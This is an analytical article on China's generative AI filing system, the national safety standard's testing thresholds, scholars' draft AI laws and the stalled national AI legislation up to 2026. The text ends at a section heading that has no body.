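# China's generative AI filing regime and the proposed national Artificial Intelligence Law

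## How generative AI services are filed, and what a national law could change

China regulates generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, mainly through filing (bei'an). A company submits a service for the public to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which reviews it and adds it to a published list. In December 2026 this system rested on ministry-level rules because China had no national AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, had put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). An official of the planning ministry made the same promise on 3 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

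No national AI bill has reached a vote. *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (Xinhua, 2026) lists no AI law among those adopted when the legislature's autumn session closed on 6 November. Members passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. What a national AI law could change depends largely on legal rank.

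### Ranks of legal instruments

In China, laws rank directly below the constitution. The National People's Congress (NPC) can pass them, but it meets in full only once a year, so its permanent body, the Standing Committee, passes most of them. The president then promulgates them, which is a formality according to NPC Observer, a site that follows the legislature, because the president has no veto. Administrative regulations, which the State Council issues on its own authority, come next. Departmental rules, which ministries and agencies write, rank below both. They may only carry out what a law or a State Council instrument already provides, and without such a basis they may not reduce anyone's rights or add to anyone's duties. Notices, guidelines and recommended technical standards rank lower still.

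Almost all of China's AI-specific regulation consists of departmental rules or lower-ranking documents. The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August that year. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), places the measures in a series that began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and synthetic media in January 2023, and reached human-like companion services in 2026. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law rank above this series. Legislators wrote all three for other purposes, though a 2025 amendment added a short passage on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

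### From a yearly plan to a vote

A Chinese bill usually first appears in a legislative plan. The NPC Standing Committee adopts a plan for each five-year term, and both it and the State Council issue yearly ones. NPC Observer points to a clause in the five-year plan that allows for unlisted bills when the Communist Party's priorities call for them. The yearly plans can also change. Standing Committee leaders approved the committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026. It was made public on 11 May, the day the State Council released its own plan, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported.

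The Standing Committee's yearly plan separates bills due for review from preparatory items. For a preparatory item, the bodies concerned are supposed to study the subject and produce a draft, which the Standing Committee takes up if circumstances suit. Changhao (2025), in *Chinese Legislature's Preliminary Agenda for 2025*, describes these "backup projects" as bills that most likely will not come up for review that year. So when the State Council listed an AI law in its 2023 plan as a bill it was preparing to submit, it showed its intention but gave little indication of timing.

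A ministry normally writes the first draft of a government bill, the Ministry of Justice revises it and consults other ministries, and the State Council approves it and sends it to the Standing Committee. Other bodies may also sponsor bills. China Justice Observer's *How Are Laws Made in China?* lists the supreme court, the supreme procuratorate, the Central Military Commission and the NPC's special committees among them.

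The bill then goes through three readings at three separate sessions. Between sessions, according to China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026), special committees give their opinions, the Constitution and Law Committee considers the text as a whole, and the legislature gathers comments from the public and from local outreach offices. The process usually takes six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer. Two readings are enough if the parties largely agree. One is enough in an emergency, or for a very narrow bill or partial amendment that has basic agreement. A comprehensive AI law would probably need all three because it affects so many ministries. If the Standing Committee first read one in February 2027, it would pass between August 2027 and April 2028 at the usual pace.

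### One chatbot's path through filing

A company in Hangzhou that has trained its own language model can use it in its own offices, or keep experimenting with it, without filing anything, because the Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. If the company offers the model to the public as a chat app, Article 17 applies. It requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

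The phrase predates generative AI chatbots. CAC rules from 2018 applied it to forums, microblogs, chat groups, live streaming and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could move people to act together. It is broad enough that, in practice, it covers a general-purpose chatbot that will discuss any subject with anyone. A tool that only cleans up scanned invoices has a much better case for not being covered.

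The company first assesses itself, then submits a file to the cyberspace office of its province, here Zhejiang. The file usually contains the assessment report, the user agreement, rules for training-data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Provincial officials read the documents and test the model. If satisfied, they pass the file to the central CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again with other departments. The Interim Measures set no deadline for either stage. After approving the file, the CAC records the service, gives it a filing number and publishes its name. The company must then display the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product page. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) repeats this duty for every live application.

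A filing covers a particular service in particular settings, and providers update it as the product changes. For example, Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, completed filing for two more settings, tablets and laptops, according to a 9 November 2026 headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

A second company that builds a homework helper on the Hangzhou model only has to register (dengji) the app with the local cyberspace office, because the app calls a model that the CAC has already filed, through a programming interface or in some other direct way. The file does not go to Beijing for a second review.

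### The numerical tests

The Hangzhou company measures itself against the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard with the number GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern what the drafters call socialist core values, from incitement to subvert state power to pornography and harmful falsehoods, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. The main thresholds are these:

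| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of the source | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type of data (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the volume of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
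| The model's answers, checked once by people and once by software | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refusal of at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refusal of at most 5% |

The drafters clearly meant the two refusal tests to counterbalance each other. A developer could pass the first by having its chatbot refuse every question that sounds political, but the chatbot would then fail the second. The bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, with at least 20 questions on each subject. Each test uses a sample of 300 questions, and the chatbot may answer at most 15 that it should refuse and refuse at most 15 that it should answer. The test for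 generated content is looser, allowing 100 bad answers out of 1,000.

Providers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly, and refresh the question banks every month.

The standard's numbers are precise, but it is less clear how binding they are. The code GB/T denotes a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate are in the main text, while the refusal rates and sample sizes are in an appendix provided "for reference". The pressure to comply comes from the filing process. Under the standard's February 2024 forerunner, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English, providers had to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they filed. The 2025 text is worded more mildly, as something that "supports" filing and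 registration work, but a company that wants a filing number has little reason to test whether this makes compliance optional. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the newer standard, finds it unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given how hard Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

### How many services have filed

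The Cyberspace Administration of China reported in a notice on 20 November that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. These totals include 133 filings and 224 registrations from September and October. Three of those filings were for services that run on the phone itself, and one was for a human-like companion.

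MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Filings had therefore grown by about two thirds in ten months, and registrations had more than doubled. Most of the rise came after a slow start, with only 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Faster growth in registrations is to be expected as more companies build on existing models and fewer train their own.

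These numbers make it hard to describe filing as open only to a handful of favoured companies. But they don't show how difficult it is to complete, because the CAC's notice counts only the services that succeeded, not the companies that the regulator turned down or that gave up after months of revisions.

### Filing and the Administrative Licensing Law

Article 2 of China's Administrative Licensing Law defines licensing as an authority examining an application and permitting the applicant to carry on a specific activity. Only laws, administrative regulations and, where necessary, State Council decisions may create national licences (Article 14). A ministry may specify how a licence created this way works (Article 16), but may not create one itself. The legislature passed the law in 2003 largely to stop departments from multiplying permits.

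The CAC's formal position is that it has not created a licence. In its notices, it refers to filing and registration, never to permission. Article 23 of the Interim Measures separately requires providers to obtain a licence where a law or administrative regulation calls for one, which implies that what Article 17 requires is not a licence. The drafting history gives this reading some support. The draft that the CAC released for comment in April 2023 would have required providers to apply to it for a security assessment before serving the public. The final text requires them to "carry out" an assessment and omits the word "before".

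Critics say the result is effectively a licence. Their best evidence is how it differs from the ordinary filing that the CAC runs for recommendation algorithms. Under the 2022 rules, a company files its algorithm within ten working days after starting the service, and the regulator must record the filing within thirty working days if the papers are complete. The Hangzhou chatbot, by contrast, must wait to launch while two levels of government examine its answers, and they can send the file back because they dislike those answers, even if the paperwork is complete. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, treat the security assessment as a pivotal step in entering the market, much as a business would treat a permit.

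The critics have the stronger case on substance, at least for a company filing its own model, because the company must apply, undergo an examination, and in practice wait to launch until it passes. Their argument is much weaker for registration.

The label also affects applicants. An authority handling a licence application must normally decide within twenty working days, which it can extend by ten. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal or sue. A company whose filing stalls cannot be sure that these rules apply to it, and it may never receive a formal refusal to challenge in court.

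A statute could settle whether filing is a licence. Legislators could openly create a licence, for all public services or only for the riskier ones, and the guarantees of the Licensing Law would then apply. Or they could define filing as only submitting information, which would end the regulator's power to hold a service back. The State Council could also create a licence by administrative regulation, without waiting for the NPC. Proposals to give filing a higher legal rank have continued into 2026.

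### What else rank decides

Penalties are the most visible difference. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, officials apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the fault, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The article sets no fine of its own, and any fine would have been small because the State Council generally caps fines that originate in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed life, health or financial security. That cap does not apply to national laws such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations.

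The rank of its rules also limits what the CAC can ask of other parts of government. Departmental rules have equal rank, each applies only within its ministry's field, and the State Council decides when two conflict. This is one reason seven agencies signed the Interim Measures. The CAC also has political influence, because the same office serves a Communist Party commission that coordinates internet policy, but this does not change the rank of its rules. A law could divide the work among ministries or give it to a new body. It could also cover subjects that no ministry may regulate alone, such as who pays when an AI system causes injury, or whether developers may train on copyrighted books.

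Judges in administrative cases must apply laws and administrative regulations, but they only "refer to" departmental rules and may disregard one that conflicts with a higher-ranking law or regulation. Similarly, under the Civil Code, breaching a mandatory provision of a law or administrative regulation can make a contract void, but breaching a departmental rule does not do so by itself. A customer who discovers that a chatbot supplier never filed therefore has a weaker case for having the contract declared void than it might have if a statute imposed the filing duty.

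## The first listings and the first scholars' drafts, 2023 to 2024

### Two listings without a deadline

The AI law first appeared in the legislative plan that the State Council (2023) released on 6 June 2023. The annex, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists 17 bills for submission to the NPC Standing Committee and names the ministry or agency responsible for drafting each. It then lists 34 more that the State Council was only "preparing to submit" (预备提请). The AI law is the twenty-fifth of these, between bills on broadcasting and pharmacists, and no drafter is listed for it.

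The State Council's 2024 legislative plan, released on 9 May, listed 21 bills for submission, according to China IP Law Update's *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that the AI law was again a preparatory project. The Standing Committee's plan, released a day earlier, listed AI only as a topic for research, according to NPC Observer (2024).

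A preparatory listing sets no date for submission, and the State Council submitted no AI bill in 2023 or 2024, but several accounts read these listings as a promise to submit the bill within the year. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) announced a submission in 2023. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, counted the bill among more than 50 measures up for review, apparently by adding the 34 preparatory bills to the 17 firm ones. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) made the same claim about 2024, in a note dated three weeks before the State Council published that year's plan. The mistake is understandable, because the 2023 annex lists the preparatory bills under the same heading as the 17 firm ones.

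### The CASS Model Law

Academics drafted an AI law ahead of the ministries. On 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released a complete bill that it called a Model Law. Zhou Hui, a CASS specialist in internet law, led the team.

Scholars' drafts of this kind have a mixed record. In 2005 scholars drafted a personal information law at a government office's request, but the effort stalled for years. According to Webster and Zhou (2023), little of the scholars' draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. They made this point in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum that Stanford University's DigiChina project published eight days after the Model Law.

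The Model Law, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), centres on a negative list of AI products. Anyone who wanted to develop or provide a listed product would first need a licence from a new National AI Office, whereas the current filing requirement does not cover development. The office would lead the drafting and updating of the list. It would consider how important a product is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it or obtained it illegally.

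An applicant would have to be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need specialist staff, working systems for quality control, data security and ethics review, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funding. The office would have ten working days for an initial review of the application and 45 days for a decision, with a possible extension of ten. It would have to give written reasons for any refusal. Each licence would cover a fixed period and scope, and the holder would have to apply again if technical improvements or new kinds of users changed the risk. Having to reapply could be more of a burden than the first application for a developer that updates its model every few weeks.

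Providers of anything not on the list would only need to file. Within ten working days of launching the service, they would have to submit their details, the types of algorithm they use and a safety self-assessment. If the papers were complete, the authority would have to record them within thirty working days, and it would have no obvious ground for delaying because an official disliked a chatbot's answers. Companies already file recommendation algorithms on these terms, so the CASS team was in effect extending the lighter of the CAC's existing procedures to AI in general.

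The CAC might get around this by citing Article 39, which requires developers and providers to carry out security evaluations under "relevant national regulations". It could argue that its pre-launch assessment is one of those evaluations.

Other duties depend on a company's place in the supply chain. Developers and providers would both have to test for security before release, respond to incidents and guard against bias. Providers, who deal with users directly, would also have to tell people that they are using AI, unless this is obvious, and audit themselves at least every two years. Providers of listed products would have to make sure that a person could intervene or take over at any time.

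The draft puts extra duties on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build applications, but it does not automatically require a licence for them. Developers would have to stop serving customers who seriously broke the law, and would be barred from abusing a dominant market position. An independent body made up mainly of outsiders would supervise development, and each developer would publish a social responsibility report every year.

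Fines could reach 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, far above what a department can impose under its own rules. A company operating without a licence could also be fined up to 4% of revenue. The clause on unlicensed operation refers to Article 32, on requests for clarification, but the drafters presumably meant Article 24, which creates the licence.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

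The CASS team released version 1.1 of its draft AI law on 7 September 2023 and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

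Version 2.0 kept licences for listed activities but narrowed the filing requirement. Zhou Hui explains the change in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays by academics, including drafters of both scholars' texts. For activities not on the list, only providers with more than a certain number of users would have to file, which exempts smaller services and companies that only develop AI. The first version had already limited the filing duty to providers, so only the user threshold was new.

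Companies had filed only 117 large models with the CAC by March 2024, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). A threshold would matter more now that the CAC also counts hundreds of registered applications, many of which presumably have few users.

The provisions on open source changed even more. Version 1.0 encouraged open-source platforms and communities but gave people who released free models no relief from its duties. Version 2.0 allowed their liability to be reduced or waived on certain conditions. Zhou Hui also describes special compliance guidelines for open-source projects, support for open-source foundations, and encouragement for government bodies to buy open-source products that meet national standards. Version 2.0 also proposed tax credits for spending on safety and special rules for using copyrighted works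 and personal information in training.

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, followed on 28 June 2025 and still describes a licensing and filing system built on a negative list. It adds a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI providers, incentives for open source, help for small companies and protection for whistleblowers. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes what appears to be the same version, and reports that it would clarify when developers may train open-source foundation models on copyrighted works. By 2025 the drafters were mainly adding protections for companies, and they had kept the division between licensing and filing in every revision.

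### "Critical AI" in the Zhang draft

A rival text appeared on 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law wrote it with six others, including an engineer from a research institute under the industry ministry. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, have no negative list. They put heavier duties on "critical AI", which covers:

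- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as power or telecoms networks
- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations specify

The authorities would decide and announce which systems are critical. A provider would have seven working days from receiving notice to file its system on a national supervision platform. The authority would have thirty working days to record the filing or ask for more material. From then on, the provider would need a security management team and a named person in charge, and would have to assess its risks every year and keep an emergency plan. Officials could test the system at random and order an outside audit.

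None of this amounts to a licence. Article 49 would require a licence only where another law or administrative regulation does, though the draft separately calls for licences for self-driving vehicles. Wang and colleagues see the draft as a shift from entry barriers to duties that begin only after the authorities designate a system as critical. That slightly overstates the change, because Article 42 would require every developer and provider to assess security risks before offering a product. However, a company could do the assessment itself and would only have to keep the report for three years. It would have no general duty to submit it.

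The draft is less clear about what would happen to the CAC's present filing. Article 53 preserves any registration that other "laws and regulations" require. Strictly, that phrase excludes departmental rules such as the Interim Measures, but Chinese drafters do not always use it strictly, and no article in the draft repeals the existing procedure.

The Zhang draft would have existing departments each supervise AI in their own field, under a national coordination mechanism, instead of creating a single AI regulator. The departments would also sort AI into grades by its importance and potential harm, and revise the grades as technology changed. Penalties for serious violations could reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, but companies that had a working compliance system and cooperated with investigators could have them reduced or waived.

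Liability also depends on whether a system is critical. If ordinary AI causes damage, the provider is liable if it breached its duties under the law. For critical AI, the provider is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. This matters to an injured person when only the provider can examine how the system works. By contrast, the DigiChina text of the first CASS version would put the burden of proof on developers and providers of any AI once they had breached a statutory duty.

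A company that builds an application on someone else's foundation model is liable if it breaks the law. The foundation model's provider shares the liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to act. Providers of open-source models never share it.

On copyright, Zhang and colleagues side firmly with developers. Article 24 would let a developer train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if its use differed from the data's original purpose or function, did not interfere with normal use and did not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would still have to mark the source conspicuously. In Yang and colleagues, Cheng Ying, the engineer on the team, makes the industrial argument that most Chinese large models train on foreign open-source datasets and that copyright makes it hard to assemble good Chinese ones. That is a reason to want more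 data, but it doesn't explain why authors should supply it for free. A compulsory licence with a fee would also make the data available, and according to Zhou Hui, version 2.0 allows for statutory licensing alongside free use.

Article 95, the boldest provision, would exclude free and open-source AI, scientific research and use at home from the law. Han Xuzhi, another member of the team, argues that people who release open models cannot effectively control what others do with them, so extra duties would damage open-source development without achieving much. Read literally, however, Article 95 would exempt a foundation model of any size from the duties on critical AI, as long as its developer released it as free and open-source. The relief in the CASS draft is easier to defend, because developers would have to meet conditions to get it.

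### One company, two products

Suppose the Hangzhou company launches its public chatbot and later builds a system that helps a power company balance its grid. The grid system has no public users, and the power company counts as an operator of critical information infrastructure.

| Rules | Public chatbot | Grid system |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Security assessment and filing before launch | No generative AI filing; the power company must seek a security review if the purchase may affect national security |
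| CASS version 1.0 | If off the list, filing within ten working days after launch | If on the list, a licence before development |
| CASS version 2.0 | If off the list, filing only above the user threshold | If on the list, a licence before development |
| Zhang draft | Own risk assessment before launch; filing only if the authorities designate it as critical | Own risk assessment before launch; filing within seven working days of notice that it is critical |

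Current rules are strictest for chatbots because the CAC is mainly concerned with what content a service might generate for the public. Both scholars' drafts would shift attention to AI used in power grids, where a failure could cut off a city's electricity.

The result under the CASS draft depends on a list that nobody has written. If the National AI Office left ordinary chatbots off the list, the company could launch first and file later. If the office listed every large public chatbot, the company would need a licence before starting development, a heavier requirement than any it faces now. The grid system is a likely candidate for the list. The two-stage review of a listed product could take about ten weeks, including the extension, if the 45 days are calendar days.

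Under the Zhang draft, the grid system counts as critical AI, but the company could still launch it without permission unless another law required a licence. The chatbot could also count as critical if its model were large enough, but this is less certain because the draft gives no figures for computing power, parameters or users.

The CASS draft would make filing a statutory duty to notify the authorities after launch, and version 2.0 would narrow that duty to larger services. The draft would replace filing with a licence for listed products. The Zhang draft would limit its own filing procedure to critical AI, but it leaves some doubt about whether the CAC could keep its existing procedure. Neither draft would give a statutory basis to the CAC's current review of chatbots before launch.

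### Objections in the DigiChina forum

The contributors to Webster and Zhou had seen only version 1.0 of the draft. Mingli Shi thought the negative list could still hold back technology if it was long, broad or vague, and pointed out that the draft had no criteria detailed enough to rule this out. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which produced the English translation, also found the text unclear about which capabilities would count as high-risk.

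The draft already offered companies some protection. The office would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect, and anyone unsure about a listed activity could ask it for clarification. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, argued that clear duties would improve the business environment. Zhou Hui later argued similarly for a list instead of graded risk categories, saying that unclear grading standards would leave companies unable to predict their costs.

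This criticism of the Zhang draft is fair, because the authorities would still have to set its grades and thresholds. But a list provides no certainty until it exists, and the office could lengthen it later. The user threshold in version 2.0 made filing less burdensome but did not address Shi's objection to licensing.

Hunter Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird was more concerned about overlap with data law. He expected companies to meet many of the new duties, such as keeping records and assessing impacts, through work they already did under the Personal Information Protection Law. He thought they would find it harder to reconcile that law's division of responsibility between companies with the draft's new roles of developer and provider, or to manage several filings and security assessments at once.

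Later versions partly address his point. Version 2.0 would relax some personal information duties during foundation model development, and version 3.0 would require an assessment of whether new and existing legal instruments suit AI. Neither change merges the separate procedures. Cheng Ying reports that companies already struggle to tell where large model evaluation ends and ethics review begins. She recommends a single system for both, with simpler filing for small firms.

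Qiheng Chen noted that version 1.0 treated open models like any others, although researchers who release them may not be able to afford continuing compliance. This criticism may have had more effect than any other. The drafters at least came to share it, and version 2.0 added relief for open models eight months later.

Opinions differed less on the proposed National AI Office itself than on whether it could work. The CASS team wanted one body in charge to prevent the overlap between regulators that Chinese critics call "nine dragons governing water". Shi pointed out that the Personal Information Protection Law had already given the CAC a coordinating role, yet supervision of privacy remained split among several ministries. She thought a new office would need its own powers to investigate and enforce, and that the law would also have to limit the powers of existing regulators. Chen asked what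 harms from AI those regulators could not already deal with under existing law.

Zhou Hui replied that version 2.0 sets out the office's responsibilities more systematically and gives it an ethics committee. That helps with the first half of Shi's advice, but giving a new body a fuller list of duties does not remove any duties from the existing bodies. The Zhang draft avoids this conflict by leaving every ministry in place, so a company whose product crossed several fields could still answer to several regulators.

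## Why the law fell back, mid-2024 to April 2026

### Wang Hongyu's order of work

By mid-2024 the State Council had listed an AI law in two successive yearly plans, and two groups of scholars had published complete drafts. On 11 July 2024 Wang Hongyu told a conference on internet law in Beijing how the legislature might proceed. Wang works in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the staff body that handles bills for the NPC Standing Committee. Geopolitechs, whose author recorded the speech, argues that Wang needed the commission's approval to give it and so effectively spoke for the institution. That seems likely, although approving the speech would not mean that the commission had decided on a bill.

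Wang wanted to start with China's existing laws. Lawmakers and judges could interpret them flexibly to settle pressing questions, such as whether developers may train large models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council could receive authority to make their own rules for particular uses of AI, as had happened with connected vehicles. Where industry urgently needed clear rules, the legislature could amend existing laws or pass short, narrow ones, which Chinese officials call "small, fast and nimble" legislation. A general AI law would cover basic questions common to the whole field, and would have to fit with the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In *Top Chinese legislative official calls for cautious, phased approach to AI law* (2024), MLex summarized his approach as inclusive, cautious and phased.

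This sequence would remove much of what the scholars had drafted. For example, Zhang and colleagues' bill included a copyright exception for AI training, while Wang would first try to reach a similar result through legal interpretation. Geopolitechs' summary of the steps does not mention filing, and nothing in the steps would have stopped the CAC from running it under ministry rules in the meantime.

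Wang justified the caution with a slogan, "不发展就是最大的不安全", or "failing to develop is the greatest insecurity". He accepted that AI carries risks, but thought pursuing safety too hard could stall the technology and make China lose its competitive position. He also cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles, as a warning about how early regulation can hurt an industry. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years, a forecast that still held in December 2026.

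Wang later developed the speech into an article for the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported on 20 April that Wang's article signalled some new priorities but largely continued the earlier thinking.

### The wording of the 2025 plans

In May 2025 the State Council dropped the AI law from its list of bills. *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) lists 16 bills for submission to the Standing Committee and 25 more in preparation, none of them on AI. The broadcasting bill, which was listed next to the AI law in 2023, is still included. AI appears only in a short sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, after several regulations on copyright and historic towns. The sentence, "推进人工智能健康发展立法工作" ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI"), doesn't specify a bill,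 drafter or stage.

The Standing Committee was more definite. Its plan, *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025), lists "legislative projects" on the healthy development of AI among its preparatory items, alongside projects on the tax system and online offences. The relevant bodies were to press ahead with research and drafting, and the committee would arrange a review "as circumstances warrant" (视情安排审议). If anything, this was firmer than the 2024 entry, which NPC Observer had read as a research topic.

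In the State Council's plan, a named bill lost its place on the preparatory list, but the subject stayed in both plans and the legislature still wanted a draft. Some commentators went too far in concluding that China had dropped the law. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) said that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder", which is too mild for the State Council's plan. The more important change may be in the phrase "legislative work", which can cover regulations and amendments as well as a new statute, so the State Council was no longer committing itself to a single law.

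Some delegates to the full NPC continued to ask for an AI law. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) records a motion in June for a law that would support innovation with state funding, and lists its status as "under deliberation". The motion was less promising than that status suggests. According to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (2026), delegates submitted 268 bills in 2025, and the committees that reviewed them had nothing meaningful to report about the AI law.

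### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

Meanwhile, the legislature followed part of Wang's advice by amending existing laws. The Standing Committee's 2025 plan listed a revision of the Cybersecurity Law for first review, and the committee passed the revision that October. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and added the law's first provision on AI, Article 20.

Before the vote, Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, said that under the draft the state would support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, build AI infrastructure, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen the monitoring, assessment and regulation of security risks (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). Article 20 imposes no duties on chatbot providers, and it does not mention filing or say who should examine a service before launch.

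The amendment is still of some help to the CAC, because a statutory instruction to strengthen AI safety supervision gives its rules a better basis than no provision at all. But such a general instruction hardly creates a licence, so anyone who thinks that filing is an unlawful licence can make the same argument as before. Six months after the amendment took effect, Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, still placed algorithm filing at the level of departmental rules in an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

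The amendment may affect providers more through its penalties, which the Interim Measures rely on. Zhao (2026), in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, says the revision strengthened legal accountability in cybersecurity. A provider that breaches the Cybersecurity Law may therefore face heavier consequences, but the revision does not make failure to file a breach of that law.

### More research in March 2026

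Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, delivered that report to the full NPC on 9 March 2026. He named dozens of laws that the committee would write or revise during the year, including ones on financial stability and Antarctica. On AI, he promised only to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors".

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compared this with the previous year's report. The wording was almost the same, except that AI had moved from a longer list of emerging technologies into its own sentence. Concordia AI did not expect a comprehensive law soon and thought lawmakers would more likely keep adding AI provisions to existing laws.

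The government sounded keener on AI legislation than the legislature did. At the same annual meeting, the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, called for progress on AI-related legislation, and the justice minister, He Rong, promised to "accelerate research and legislation" on AI. The new five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, called for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, so the filing system had support at the highest level of planning even though the law's future was uncertain.

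### Competition and the economy

No official appears to have explained publicly why the State Council changed its wording in 2025. Officials have given general reasons for legislating slowly, most fully in Wang's speech. Analysts have had to infer the rest from the timing and from the government's other actions at the time.

Wang linked AI legislation to competition between major powers. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly in its 2025 history of China's AI policy that the leadership loosens control when China seems technologically or economically weak and tightens it when the country seems strong. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, just as the economy was struggling and the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips. The government then softened the CAC's draft rules on generative AI and, according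 to Carnegie, delayed the national law as part of the same push for growth.

The softened rules are good evidence for the theory that weakness holds regulation back and confidence brings it on, but the timing of the law is not. The State Council first listed the law in June 2023, when youth unemployment reached 21.3%. It removed the bill in May 2025, about four months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, in Carnegie's account, restored the leadership's confidence. Both moves were the opposite of what the theory would predict. A lag may explain part of this, because officials prepare yearly plans well in advance. The Standing Committee had approved its 2025 plan in principle in December 2024, before DeepSeek's release.

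Carnegie argues that the two conditions had diverged by 2025, when the technology looked strong but the economy stayed weak, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. That describes 2025 fairly, but a theory with two causes that push in opposite directions can explain a law, a delay or almost any outcome in between.

A pro-growth government might also want an AI law. The June 2025 motion was largely about helping industry, and both scholars' drafts would have given developers easier access to training data. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026) quotes experts who consider the rule of law crucial for innovation. Competition with the United States therefore explains officials' preference for a permissive law better than it explains the lack of any law.

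### Fast technology and working rules

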